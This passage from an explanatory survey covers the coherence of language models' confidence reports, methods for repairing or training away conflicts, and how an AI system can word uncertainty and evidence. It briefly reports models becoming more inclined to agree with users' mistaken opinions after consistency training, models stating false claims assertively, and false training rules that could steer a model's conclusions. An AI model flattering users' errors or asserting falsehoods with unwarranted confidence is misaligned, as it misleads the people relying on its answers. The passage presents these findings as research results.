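The best two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is good enough for most purposes. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly deviated from consistency in different directions as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings would help. Gemini's deviated in the same direction however Potash phrased the question. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and repeatedly wrong on a few. Its persistent gap is larger than its average gap because the persistent figure squares the gaps before averaging, which gives more weight to large errors. These estimates come from only 57 items, and the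 persistent gaps for Opus, Grok and GLM are statistically compatible with zero.

All the models did well when an item stated every number and needed only a calculation. They did worse with verbal descriptions such as "usually", and worst when X was a conjunction of several linked claims. On the hardest items, the average gap reached 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Haiku tended to assign a conjunction a higher probability than its own figures implied, as people often do, while Gemini tended to assign a lower one.

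The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens. That comparison mixes different developers and training methods, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model, and again found no sign that the wording with more reasoning gave a more coherent answer.

When a model's two routes gave answers more than 0.5 apart, its direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed. Part of this increase follows from arithmetic, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. When the two conflicted, the direct answer was usually the less accurate one for Gemini and the more accurate one for Haiku.

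### Judgments about evidence

All these tests concern how probable claims are. There is much less research on whether models make sound judgments about support.

The closest study, *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025), concerns conditionals, sentences of the form "If A, then B". It uses the example "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". Most people find this sentence odd because, although the TV will very probably be working, the socks have nothing to do with it. In Carnap's terms, B is firm given A, but A does not support B. People's ratings of conditionals depend on both the probability of B given A and the connection between A and B.

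Orth and colleagues tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all from 2024, on 144 of these sentences, in which A supported B, counted against it or was irrelevant. Three of the four models took account of both factors, though less systematically than people. After allowing for conditional probability, the large Qwen model rated sentences in which A supported B 0.30 higher than irrelevant ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also rated sentences in which A counted against B 0.20 higher than irrelevant ones, so it was responding partly to any connection between A and B. For the large Llama model, support made a difference of only 0.01, which rose to 0.19 when the prompt included three worked examples.

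Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol biological hypotheses, such as that a drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell, and then up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time. They used the models' own probabilities to measure how much each result supported the hypothesis, calculating its *weight of evidence* as the change in the hypothesis's log-odds. On average, the models raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after refuting ones and changed them very little after inconclusive ones.

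The sizes of the updates were less sound. Igoe and colleagues compared them with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true and found that the models updated too much. For example, if updates are twice as large as they should be on the log-odds scale, a model that multiplies its odds by 4 after a result should only have doubled them. Imran and colleagues found that older, smaller models updated too little, but they compared the updates with the models' own probabilities, not with outcomes. The order of the results also affected the models' beliefs, although the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order.

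Irrelevant evidence may change a model's confidence on some measures but not others. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that it made a statistically significant difference to confidence based on token probabilities, but not to stated or sampled confidence. This is weak evidence, because the study made 18 such comparisons and about one would reach significance by chance.

No published study appears to test whether language models follow the special consequence condition. Orth and colleagues' sentences pair a piece of evidence with one claim, and Igoe and colleagues do not compare a hypothesis with its consequences. A test would need evidence, a claim and something the claim entails. For example, a researcher could tell a model that a playing card is black, then ask whether this supports "ace of spades" and whether it supports "ace". The researcher could also ask for the probability of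 each claim before and after giving the evidence, since a model might give all four probabilities correctly and still answer that the evidence supports both claims. The test would have to include cases like this one, where the evidence supports a claim but not what the claim entails, because in many everyday cases it supports both, and a model that always answered yes would get those right.

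## Why models' confidence reports conflict and how the conflicts can be reduced

A language model's confidence reports can conflict even when its training has gone as intended, because models learn mainly by predicting text written by people who disagree with one another.

### Authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that a model can predict its training text perfectly and still give the same claim different probabilities in different styles of question. Suppose two authors each write 1,000 passages about a claim. One always asserts it, and writes 700 formal passages and 300 casual ones. The other always denies it, and writes 300 formal passages and 700 casual ones. Assertions make up 70% of the formal passages and 30% of the casual ones, so a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is casual. In general, the two probabilities are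 (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between author and style (0.4 in this example). If a ticket pays $1 when the claim is true, someone who sells one for $0.70 in the formal style and buys one for $0.30 in the casual style gains $0.40 whether or not the claim is true.

The model's figures are coherent within each style. When asked formally, it gives 0.7 to the claim and 0.3 to its negation, so a tester who used only formal questions would find no inconsistency. Similarly, a violation of monotonicity might appear only when a tester compares the model's answer to a formal question about one claim with its answer to a casual question about a consequence of that claim.

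More text or a larger model would not help, because 0.7 and 0.3 are the correct predictions of what the authors wrote. Dragonevskiy objects that the training rewards a model for imitating authors, whereas a user wants an answer that doesn't depend on how they phrase the question.

He also asked small Qwen2.5 models the same questions in Russian and in English. The probabilities in the two languages differed on average by about 0.30 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.04 for the 3-billion model and 0.13 for the 7-billion model. The theorem would lead us to expect such differences, but he notes that they don't test it. A model may read one language better than the other. Some conflicts also come from the researcher's procedure. He had to discard his first run because one answer option began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers.

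### Questions answered one at a time

The usual training methods score each answer separately. As Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), such scores don't penalize a model for giving two answers that cannot both be right. They accept that consistency might emerge anyway from enough varied data, but doubt that much more data is available.

People also use models one question at a time. If a user asks how likely bacterial pneumonia is in one conversation and how likely pneumonia is in another, and the system keeps no memory between them, the model has no record of the first probability it gave. It could stay consistent only by working out, each time, what it would say about the related claims. Andrews and Sarkar's model became almost coherent when it was given all the questions together, and they suggest training models to reason through related events before answering a single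 question.

A model may also fail to combine two pieces of knowledge. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a question-answering model called Macaw that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" The inference is easy with both premises in view, but the last question mentions only sparrows, not birds.

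Further training can introduce conflicts. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and measured how many different positions they took. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 1.06 effective positions per question. Training on a narrow task multiplied a model's effective number of positions by about 1.1 to 2.3. The two least consistent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so part of the effect may be general damage to the models.

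### Moving reports to the nearest coherent set

A user can repair conflicting confidence reports without changing the model. They collect the reports, write down how the claims are logically related, and replace the figures with the nearest coherent ones. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "this patient has bacterial pneumonia" (A) and 0.3 to "this patient has pneumonia" (B). The user could lower the figure for A, raise the figure for B, or change both. The table shows the total Brier score in each case.

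| Figures for A and B | Both true | Only B true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (original) | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 (lower A) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 (raise B) | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.62 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (move both) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

All three repairs are coherent, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one. Moving both figures to 0.6 is the smallest change and the only one that improves the score in every case. It is a sensible default when the user has no evidence about which figure is wrong, but usually there is some. If the model overlooked a positive culture in the case notes when it gave 0.3, the user should raise B to 0.9. If the 0.3 rests on a clear chest X-ray and the 0.9 is a guess from a cough, the user should lower A.

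A user who trusts one figure more, but not completely, can use a weighted average. Counting the figure for A three times as heavily as the figure for B gives (3 × 0.9 + 0.3)/4, or 0.75, for both. This average is not guaranteed to beat the original pair, because only a shared figure between 0.50 and about 0.67 does so in every case. That seems acceptable when the user has a good reason to trust the figure for A more.

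The stability of an answer is one clue to which report to trust. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compare a model's replies to a question with its replies when an irrelevant sentence on the same topic comes first. For instance, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Answers that changed less were more often correct. On a set of short factual questions, stability ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 82% of the time, averaged over 16 models. Agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question did so 79% of the time, and the models' stated confidence was no better than chance. On high-school statistics, however, the figure for stability was only 60%. Stability also can't reveal a mistake that nearly all the training text shares, since the model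 would repeat it in any context.

The best rule may also differ between models, as Potash's opposite results for Gemini and Claude Haiku suggest.

Dragonevskiy tried the neutral repair on 206 pairs of claims about real things. For pairs of a claim and its negation, the share of figures on the correct side of 0.5 rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. For pairs of two wordings of the same claim, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the Brier score. If a true claim gets 0.60 in one wording and 0.30 in another, moving both to 0.45 lowers the total score from 0.65 to about 0.61, but it also moves the first figure to the wrong side of 0.5, where the second already was. The repair can therefore give more wrong answers to a user who only wants yes or no.

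### Relations guessed by a second model

Writing down the logical relations by hand is slow. Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, was an early attempt to automate it. One model answers the questions, and a second model estimates whether each answer entails or contradicts another. A solver then looks for the highest-scoring way to label the answers true or false. In the simplest version, accepting an answer that has probability p multiplies the score by the odds, p/(1 − p), and breaking a relation multiplies the score by 1 minus the second model's confidence in that relation.

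In the pneumonia example, suppose the second model's confidence that A entails B is c. Accepting both claims scores 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9. Rejecting both scores 1. Accepting only A scores 9 × (1 − c). ConCoRD therefore accepts both claims if c is above about 0.57, and otherwise accepts only A, which leaves the conflict in place. It never rejects A, because 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.3 is. Favoring the more extreme figure is reasonable only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

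Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on 12,636 simple facts about 85 subjects, with two sizes of Macaw. For the larger one, ConCoRD changed 1,000 answers, improving 723 and worsening 277. A similar share of its changes to answers about photographs were harmful, and in one of those cases a correct answer was overturned by a wrong one in which the model had high confidence. The relations that the second model predicted gave better results than a list compiled by people, so hand-written rules are not necessarily safer.

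Repair is no longer guaranteed to improve accuracy when it relies on a false entailment. Suppose a checker wrongly decides that "this patient has a cough" entails "this patient has pneumonia", and the model gives the two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. These probabilities need no repair, but the checker's mistake could lead to both being moved to 0.6. If the patient has a cough but no pneumonia, that change worsens the total Brier score from 0.10 to 0.52.

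A more cautious repair would allow for doubt about the entailment. If the checker assigns a probability of 0.8 to A entailing B, Garber's construction implies that A's probability can exceed B's by at most 0.2. The closest probabilities to 0.9 and 0.3 that satisfy this limit are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B.

A solver also makes answers consistent only within a single call, as Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) point out in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. A user who asks about pneumonia again tomorrow, alongside different questions, may get a different repaired figure.

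### Training against a bettor

Training can in principle make a model's confidence figures consistent before anyone collects them. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson reported in 2023 that language models trained on synthetic text became more coherent through self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. Dragonevskiy instead trains the model against a bettor. While the model learns to answer factual questions, the bettor looks for bets that guarantee a profit against its figures, and the model's penalty grows with that profit. The bettor can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim stated in two languages.

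The first experiment used the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It measured the error for a claim and its negation as half the difference between 1 and the sum of the probabilities the model gave them. On claims that were not in the training data, the median error was 0.331 after training on facts alone and 0.003 with the bettor. But two of the four runs with the bettor collapsed, scoring no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that in such collapses the model either gave every claim about 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. A bettor who knows only logic cannot profit from either pattern.

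To fix this, he added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on some of the claims whose truth he knew. The table shows results averaged over repeated runs of the second experiment. The last column is half the difference between the Russian and English figures.

| Training | Median error for negation | Average error between languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
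| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with all three parts, compared with 83.2% for training on facts alone, and eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. The Brier penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negation, while the bettor accounts for all of the improvement between languages. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight on the bettor's profit and kept the best version from each run, so the calibration term may not be the only reason the runs avoided collapse. However, the runs in a smaller test at the original weight also did well.

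None of these bets involved one claim entailing a different one, so the experiments provide little evidence about monotonicity. The closest test is the one for conjunctions, which the bettor never used. In the first experiment, the average error for conjunctions was 0.070 before any training and 0.069 after training with the bettor. Training on facts alone raised it to 0.118, so the bettor seems to have prevented that increase without improving on the original model.

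A later experiment replaced the ideal bettor with a small neural network that had to find profitable bets itself. It chose among real bets and decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim, without being told which were which. By the end it was putting about 75% of its budget on real bets, up from about half. This matters for ordinary text, where nobody supplies a list of logical relations. But the effect of the training depended partly on wording. When Dragonevskiy tested another model, Phi-3.5, on a phrasing of negation that was absent from its training, the error was still far below that of the model trained on facts alone, but hundreds of times larger than for the familiar wording.

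### Certainty that looks like coherence

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model seemed almost perfectly coherent before any of this training, with a median error of 0.0001 within a single format. But Dragonevskiy found that, for every type of claim, at least 90% of the model's confidence figures were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. A model that is always nearly certain passes the negation test whenever it says yes to a claim and no to its negation, even if both answers are wrong. The problem does not affect every model, since SmolLM3-3B, from another developer, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones.

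High coherence is therefore weak evidence that a model handles uncertainty well. A useful test would report the spread and accuracy of the model's confidence figures alongside any measure of coherence.

Training the larger model with the bettor reduced its median error for negation to zero, but accuracy on facts collapsed to 51% in one of the four runs. Dragonevskiy later tried two other settings, with two runs each, and accuracy did not collapse in any of them. These four runs are too few to establish that the new settings are reliable.

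### Penalties that need no correct answers

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a training penalty based on the measure from the stock forecasts, the largest profit per ticket that a bettor could guarantee. A model with zero penalty passes every other test of coherence on the same figures. The penalty does not depend on actual outcomes, so a developer can invent unlimited practice problems. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways so that the penalty also covers conflicts between wordings. He reports no training experiments of his own.

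When A is 0.9 and B is 0.3, the penalty is 0.30, half the gap. Lowering A by 0.01 reduces it exactly as much as raising B by 0.01, so the penalty doesn't determine which figure should change. Andrews regards the penalty as an addition to other training signals, since a coherent model can have terrible beliefs.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model's statements and behavior to agree, with the developer choosing which to hold fixed and which to change. They trained a model to imitate flips of biased coins and also asked it for each coin's chance of heads. When the two disagreed, they held the flips fixed and trained only the stated chances. On coins not used in this training, the stated chances went from explaining 24% of the variation in the model's flips to explaining 64%. The flips were clearly the better evidence because the model had learned them from data. When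 two confidence figures conflict, a developer may have no such reason to hold one of them fixed.

### Training on logical rules

Calanzone and colleagues train models on a list of rules, such as "if an albatross is a bird, then an albatross can fly". Their penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, calculated as if the model's figures for the separate claims were independent. For "if A then B", that probability is

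1 − Pr(A) × (1 − Pr(B)).

With A at 0.9 and B at 0.3, the probability is 0.37 and the penalty is about 0.99. Unlike Andrews's penalty, this one falls faster when B rises than when A falls. It also applies to coherent figures: if both claims are at 0.5, the probability is 0.75 and the penalty is about 0.29. The penalty is zero only if A is at 0 or B is at 1, so it pushes a model towards certainty. That does little harm for settled facts about albatrosses, but it would be a bad way to train a forecaster. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns.

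Most of their experiments used LLaMA-2, which is now an old model. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and the last two columns measure how often the model's answers are consistent with each other.

| LLaMA-2 7B | Accuracy on facts | Implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Trained on implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Trained on implications and negations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

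After training on implications alone, the model almost always gave the same answer to a claim and its negation. It did this far more often than before training, which a test covering only implications would have missed. Training on both rules gave the best balance but was somewhat less accurate than training on implications alone. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, though less so than ordinary training on the facts. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can harm a model's consistency and fluency, and that someone could deliberately use false rules to steer its conclusions. A false rule does more harm in training than in a single repair because it affects every later answer.

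### Consistent mistakes

Some methods take the model's own earlier answers as the standard. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) concerns models that decide whether something complies with a set of rules. The researchers first tried training on examples of consistent reasoning, but this carried over poorly to new cases. They then rewarded the model when its verdict on the whole set agreed with the original model's verdicts on each rule separately. If the original model was wrong about one rule, the model being trained earns more reward by making its overall verdict wrong too.

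If a model gives 0.9 to a false claim and 0.3 to a false consequence of it, training for consistency could raise the 0.3 instead of lowering the 0.9. The user would then lose the only sign of an error. Pres, Li and colleagues therefore recommend combining any consistency penalty with a score based on correct answers. They cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users' mistaken opinions.

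Training on real outcomes may reduce conflicts without this risk. According to Andrews, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its violations on the consistency tests of Paleka and colleagues, although consistency was not part of the reward. But outcomes take time, and some questions never get a clear answer. For those questions, a consistency penalty can still help, provided the model also learns from enough questions with known answers to keep its confidence figures in line with actual outcomes.

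## How an AI system can word confidence and evidence

Most users see a model's confidence only in its wording, such as "probably" or "I think". Even coherent probabilities can mislead people if the wording is careless. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should express uncertainty.

### What developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want Claude's uncertainty to be calibrated and based on evidence and sound reasoning, even if this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. They also want Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A model could meet either requirement without the other. If it is 95% sure of claims that are true only 60% of the time and calls them "almost certain", it reports its confidence accurately but is badly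 calibrated. If it is rightly 60% sure but says "almost certain", it is calibrated but overstates its confidence.

Askell and colleagues also rule out creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications. They count deliberately vague answers as dishonest too when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. A system therefore shouldn't hide a conflict between two of its estimates by calling both claims "possible".

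Their section on honesty does not mention consistency between related claims. The nearest requirement is that Claude's final response should not contradict its completed reasoning. For example, if Claude's reasoning gives bacterial pneumonia a probability of 0.45, the response should not call that diagnosis likely. But answers in two separate conversations could each match their own reasoning and still conflict.

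OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a new version organized around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

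OpenAI (2025) gave detailed advice on wording in its October 2025 guidance, though later revisions may have changed it. A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. This matters more when uncertainty is high or a mistake would have serious consequences. Unless someone asks for percentages, the model should use ordinary language, such as "I think" for a best guess that could well be wrong, or "if my sources are correct" when the reason for doubt matters. For uncertain quantities, it should give round numbers or a range.

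That advice doesn't mention logical relations between claims either. A separate passage, on sycophancy, requires that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question. This covers two wordings of the same claim, but not a claim and its consequence.

### When to add a hedge

In 2025, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes when a model is asked a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't determine how sure a model must be before it answers without hedging, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

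| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 1 | −2 |
| Hedged answer | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, a hedged answer is worth 0.7p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, which is better than nothing when p is above about 0.42. A confident answer is worth p − 2(1 − p), which is better than a hedged one when p is above about 0.83. If a confident mistake could poison someone, its value might be −10 instead of −2, and the model should then hedge unless p is above about 0.97.

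The same hedge can express very different probabilities. "I think" might mean 0.6 in an answer about a film and 0.95 in an answer about a drug dose. This is reasonable as a warning, but it makes the phrase a poor guide to probability.

Coherent probabilities can also look inconsistent when a model decides separately how much to hedge each claim. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a mushroom in a photograph is a golden chanterelle and 92% sure that it is edible. The name seems harmless, so the model states it without a hedge, but it hedges about edibility. A user who hears only "That's a golden chanterelle" can look up whether chanterelles are edible and then eat the mushroom. The model should therefore hedge the name as well, because the stakes of a claim include the stakes of whatever the user is likely to infer from it.

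### A medical conversation

Suppose a user describes a fever and a cough and asks an AI system about pneumonia. The user then adds that a blood test found a high level of a substance that tends to rise in bacterial infections. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 patients with the same symptoms.

| | All patients | Patients with the high result |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia | 300 | 180 |
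| Other pneumonia | 300 | 60 |
| No pneumonia | 400 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

The result raises the probability of bacterial pneumonia from 30% to 45%. It lowers the probability of other pneumonia from 30% to 15%, so the probability of pneumonia stays at 60%. Many of the patients without pneumonia have a high result because they have a bacterial infection somewhere else.

Here, either of the claims "this supports X" and "X is likely" can be true without the other. The result supports bacterial pneumonia, which the patient probably doesn't have, but it doesn't support pneumonia in general, which the patient probably does have.

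The reply "Your blood test supports bacterial pneumonia, so it's now more likely that you have pneumonia" would be misleading. The first half is true, but the second half is false and would follow only under the special consequence condition, which fails for support. Leaving out the second half could still mislead the user, who may well conclude from the first half alone that they probably have bacterial pneumonia and that pneumonia in general has become more likely.

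A better reply gives the earlier probability, the new probability and the direction of change for both claims:

"Before this test, I put the chance of pneumonia at about 60% and the chance of bacterial pneumonia at about 30%. The result raises the chance of bacterial pneumonia to about 45%, so it's still slightly more likely that you don't have it. Your chance of having some kind of pneumonia is still about 60%, because the result makes the other kinds less likely."

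The system can convey most of this without percentages. It could say that bacterial pneumonia is more likely than before the test, but the chance is still slightly less than even. It could add that pneumonia of some kind is still more likely than not, but no more likely than before. Some people will prefer this wording. Askell and colleagues describe a person with a difficult diagnosis who may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and suggest that Claude gently find out what the person wants to know.

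Percentages are more useful when someone has to make a decision. Whether to start antibiotics depends partly on the 45%, and whether to order a chest X-ray depends partly on the 60%. Neither depends directly on how much the test changed the figure, but the change matters because the user may combine the system's answer with other information. A user who already knows about the 60% and is then told that the test "supports pneumonia" might count this as further evidence and raise the figure to 70%.

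The wording should also match the strength of the support. A high result is about 1.9 times as common in patients with bacterial pneumonia as in other patients, so "strongly supports" would exaggerate the evidence. For pneumonia of any kind, the ratio is exactly 1, because 40% of patients with pneumonia and 40% of those without it have a high result.

A developer could give a system a fixed vocabulary, such as "possible" for 25% to 50%, "probable" for 50% to 80% and "very probable" above that. Like rounding, this can produce ties between a claim and its consequence, but it can't put them in the wrong order. It can also hide changes. Bacterial pneumonia would be "possible" both before and after the blood test, although its probability rose by half. The vocabulary would also need words for changes, such as "more likely than before".

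### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' hedging reflects their internal uncertainty. It mostly didn't across a wide range of models and tasks, and the models often stated false claims assertively. Ordinary prompting helped only slightly, and some methods for matching confidence to factual accuracy made the hedging less faithful to internal uncertainty. This is possible because accurate confidence and faithful wording are separate requirements, as they are in Anthropic's document. Prompts based on ideas about how people monitor their own thinking worked better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%.

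In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates moved closer to that confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

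The models in both studies are now old, so the size of the errors may have changed. The effect of length comes from readers, though, so there is less reason to expect it to have gone away. In the medical conversation, a long explanation of why a blood test points to bacterial pneumonia could make the diagnosis seem more certain than a short one that gives the same probability.

Neither study tested whether readers distinguish "the evidence supports this" from "this is likely". An experiment could show people the two replies about the blood test and ask how probable pneumonia was before and after the test. Until then, it seems safer to state the level of confidence and the change in it separately than to rely on the word "supports". Even trained facial examiners struggled with the phrase "strong support".

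### When a user points out a conflict

Suppose a system has put the probability of bacterial pneumonia at 60% and of pneumonia at 50%, and the user objects that bacterial pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia. Pneumonia can't be less likely than bacterial pneumonia, so at least one of the figures must change. The system should first check whether it gave the 50% before the blood test, in which case that figure is merely out of date.

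If the system based both figures on the same information, it should correct the one with weaker support. If neither is clearly weaker, it could move both to 55%, but that would implausibly leave no probability for any other kind of pneumonia. It is usually better to estimate both again, starting with the general claim. If pneumonia now seems 60% likely, and about three quarters of such cases are bacterial, the figures become 60% for pneumonia and 45% for bacterial pneumonia.

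The reply should acknowledge the conflict, give the old and new figures and explain the change. It might say, "You're right, those figures can't both be correct. I overlooked your chest X-ray when I gave 50% for pneumonia. I now put pneumonia at 70% and bacterial pneumonia at 60%." If the system advised against a further test because of the 50%, it should also reconsider that advice. A user may have acted on the old figure and may not notice that the advice depended on it. If the system has no good reason for the new figures, it should admit that they are a compromise.

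A user can also be wrong about an entailment. Suppose the system gives 70% to "this patient has a bacterial chest infection" and 60% to "this patient has pneumonia", and the user insists that the first entails the second. Bacterial bronchitis is a counterexample, because it is a bacterial chest infection but not pneumonia. The two figures are coherent if the chance of a bacterial chest infection without pneumonia is at least 10%. The system should keep both figures and explain why the entailment fails. OpenAI advised in 2025 that a model should not change its position solely to agree with the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

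When the system has no record of the earlier conversation, it can still agree that the two figures conflict if the user has quoted them correctly, and then estimate both again.

### When a detailed story seems likelier than a general claim

A manager asks an AI system how likely it is that a product will launch late, and the system replies 25%. The manager then asks how likely it is that three things will all happen: a supplier fails to deliver a part, engineers have to redesign the product, and the product launches late. The story is vivid and fits what the manager has said about the supplier, so the system replies 35%.

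An AI system can estimate a specific claim's probability as a share of the general claim's probability, so that the specific claim never comes out as more likely. If the chance of a late launch is 25%, and one particular scenario would account for about 40% of late launches, that scenario's probability is 0.25 × 0.40, or about 10%.

Sometimes the system should raise its figure for a late launch instead of lowering its figure for the story, because thinking through the details may reveal a danger it overlooked in its first answer. If the supplier is already bankrupt and nobody else makes the part, the story might have a probability of 35%. A late launch must then be at least that likely, and more likely still if other things could delay it.

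The system should give the user both figures together. It could say that a late launch is about 25% likely, that supplier trouble is the most likely single cause, and that this particular story has about a 10% chance. If the manager's information about the supplier is good evidence for the story, the system should say that separately. If a reply mentions only the evidence or only the probability, the user can more easily confuse the two, and that confusion may explain the results of the Linda experiment.

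### When a mathematical claim is unproved

An AI system asked about an open problem should first check whether it is still open. A model trained before October 2026 might report that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is probably true, although AI has since refuted it. A quick search can replace a careful probability estimate with a definite answer.

Calculation may also settle the matter. The 2025 guidance from OpenAI uses the example of MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length code. The code for "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can give it from memory. For "gremlin", the model should say it is not sure and recommend a tool that calculates the code. Stating a wrong code without qualification is the worst response, but "I believe it's" followed by a wrong code is also a violation. If the system has such a tool, it should use it.

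When neither a search nor a calculation settles the question, the system can give a probability and say what it is based on. "Nobody has proved this, but it holds in every case that people have checked" describes a different kind of evidence from "most experts believe this", and the user may trust one more than the other. The system should also compare its probability with any it has already given for known consequences of the claim.

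When a proof has a gap, an AI system can often be certain that the result follows from an assumption but unsure of the assumption itself, and it should say which of the two it is sure about. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model gives a wrong answer to a competition problem but points out that it relied on an assumption it was unsure of. OpenAI treats this as a minor issue. It treats a confident wrong solution as a violation, along with a reply that says only that the question is too hard.

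### When an answer makes many claims

A long answer may well contain a mistake even if each claim in it is very probable. A general warning at the end is accurate but doesn't help the user find the mistake. In 2025, OpenAI allowed a model to put a qualifier either near the doubtful part or at the end. Putting it near the doubtful part is usually better, because the user can then check that part and rely on the rest.

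Suppose an AI system's report on a company contains 40 claims, 35 taken from audited accounts and five inferred from news stories. The system should mark the five as inferences. It should also check which claims its recommendation depends on, since a wrong date in the company's history may not matter, but a wrong figure for its debt could reverse the conclusion. If the system is even slightly unsure of a claim that the recommendation depends on, the user needs to know.

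When the user finds an error, the system should look for others with the same cause. If a debt figure in a report is wrong because the system read the accounts for the wrong year, other figures from those accounts are probably wrong too, and correcting only the debt figure would leave the report misleading. A spelling mistake gives little reason to recheck the debt figure.

### How much checking is reasonable

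A system that has just estimated probabilities for "bacterial pneumonia" and "pneumonia", or for "A and B" and "A", can easily check before it answers that the first is no higher than the second. There is no good excuse for getting this wrong within one conversation. Estimating related claims together also takes little effort, and it removed nearly all the incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts. Longer reasoning is not a reliable substitute, as Potash found no sign that it made answers more coherent.

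Other checks require the system to search for the entailment first, and are worthwhile only if the expected benefit to the user exceeds that effort. Suppose a check costs $0.02 in computing, finds a conflict in 5% of answers, and half of those conflicts would change a decision. The check then changes one decision in 40, so it is worthwhile if a better decision is worth more than 40 × $0.02, or $0.80, on average. If the user also has to wait for a minute that they value at $0.50, the threshold rises to 40 × $0.52, or $20.80.

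By this reasoning, a system needn't search for hidden connections between its answers to two trivia questions, but it should look much harder before someone chooses a medical treatment or invests their savings. An entailment that is hard to prove is worth looking for only if a lot depends on it or the user has asked about it. Once someone has pointed it out, the system only has to verify it and correct its confidence figures.

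A system that has skipped a check that takes a lot of computation can say so. "I estimated these separately and haven't checked that they fit together" is useful to someone about to combine ten forecasts in a spreadsheet, but would be clutter in a casual answer about the weather. Askell and colleagues explicitly don't want Claude to hedge everything, and a warning on every answer soon stops being informative.
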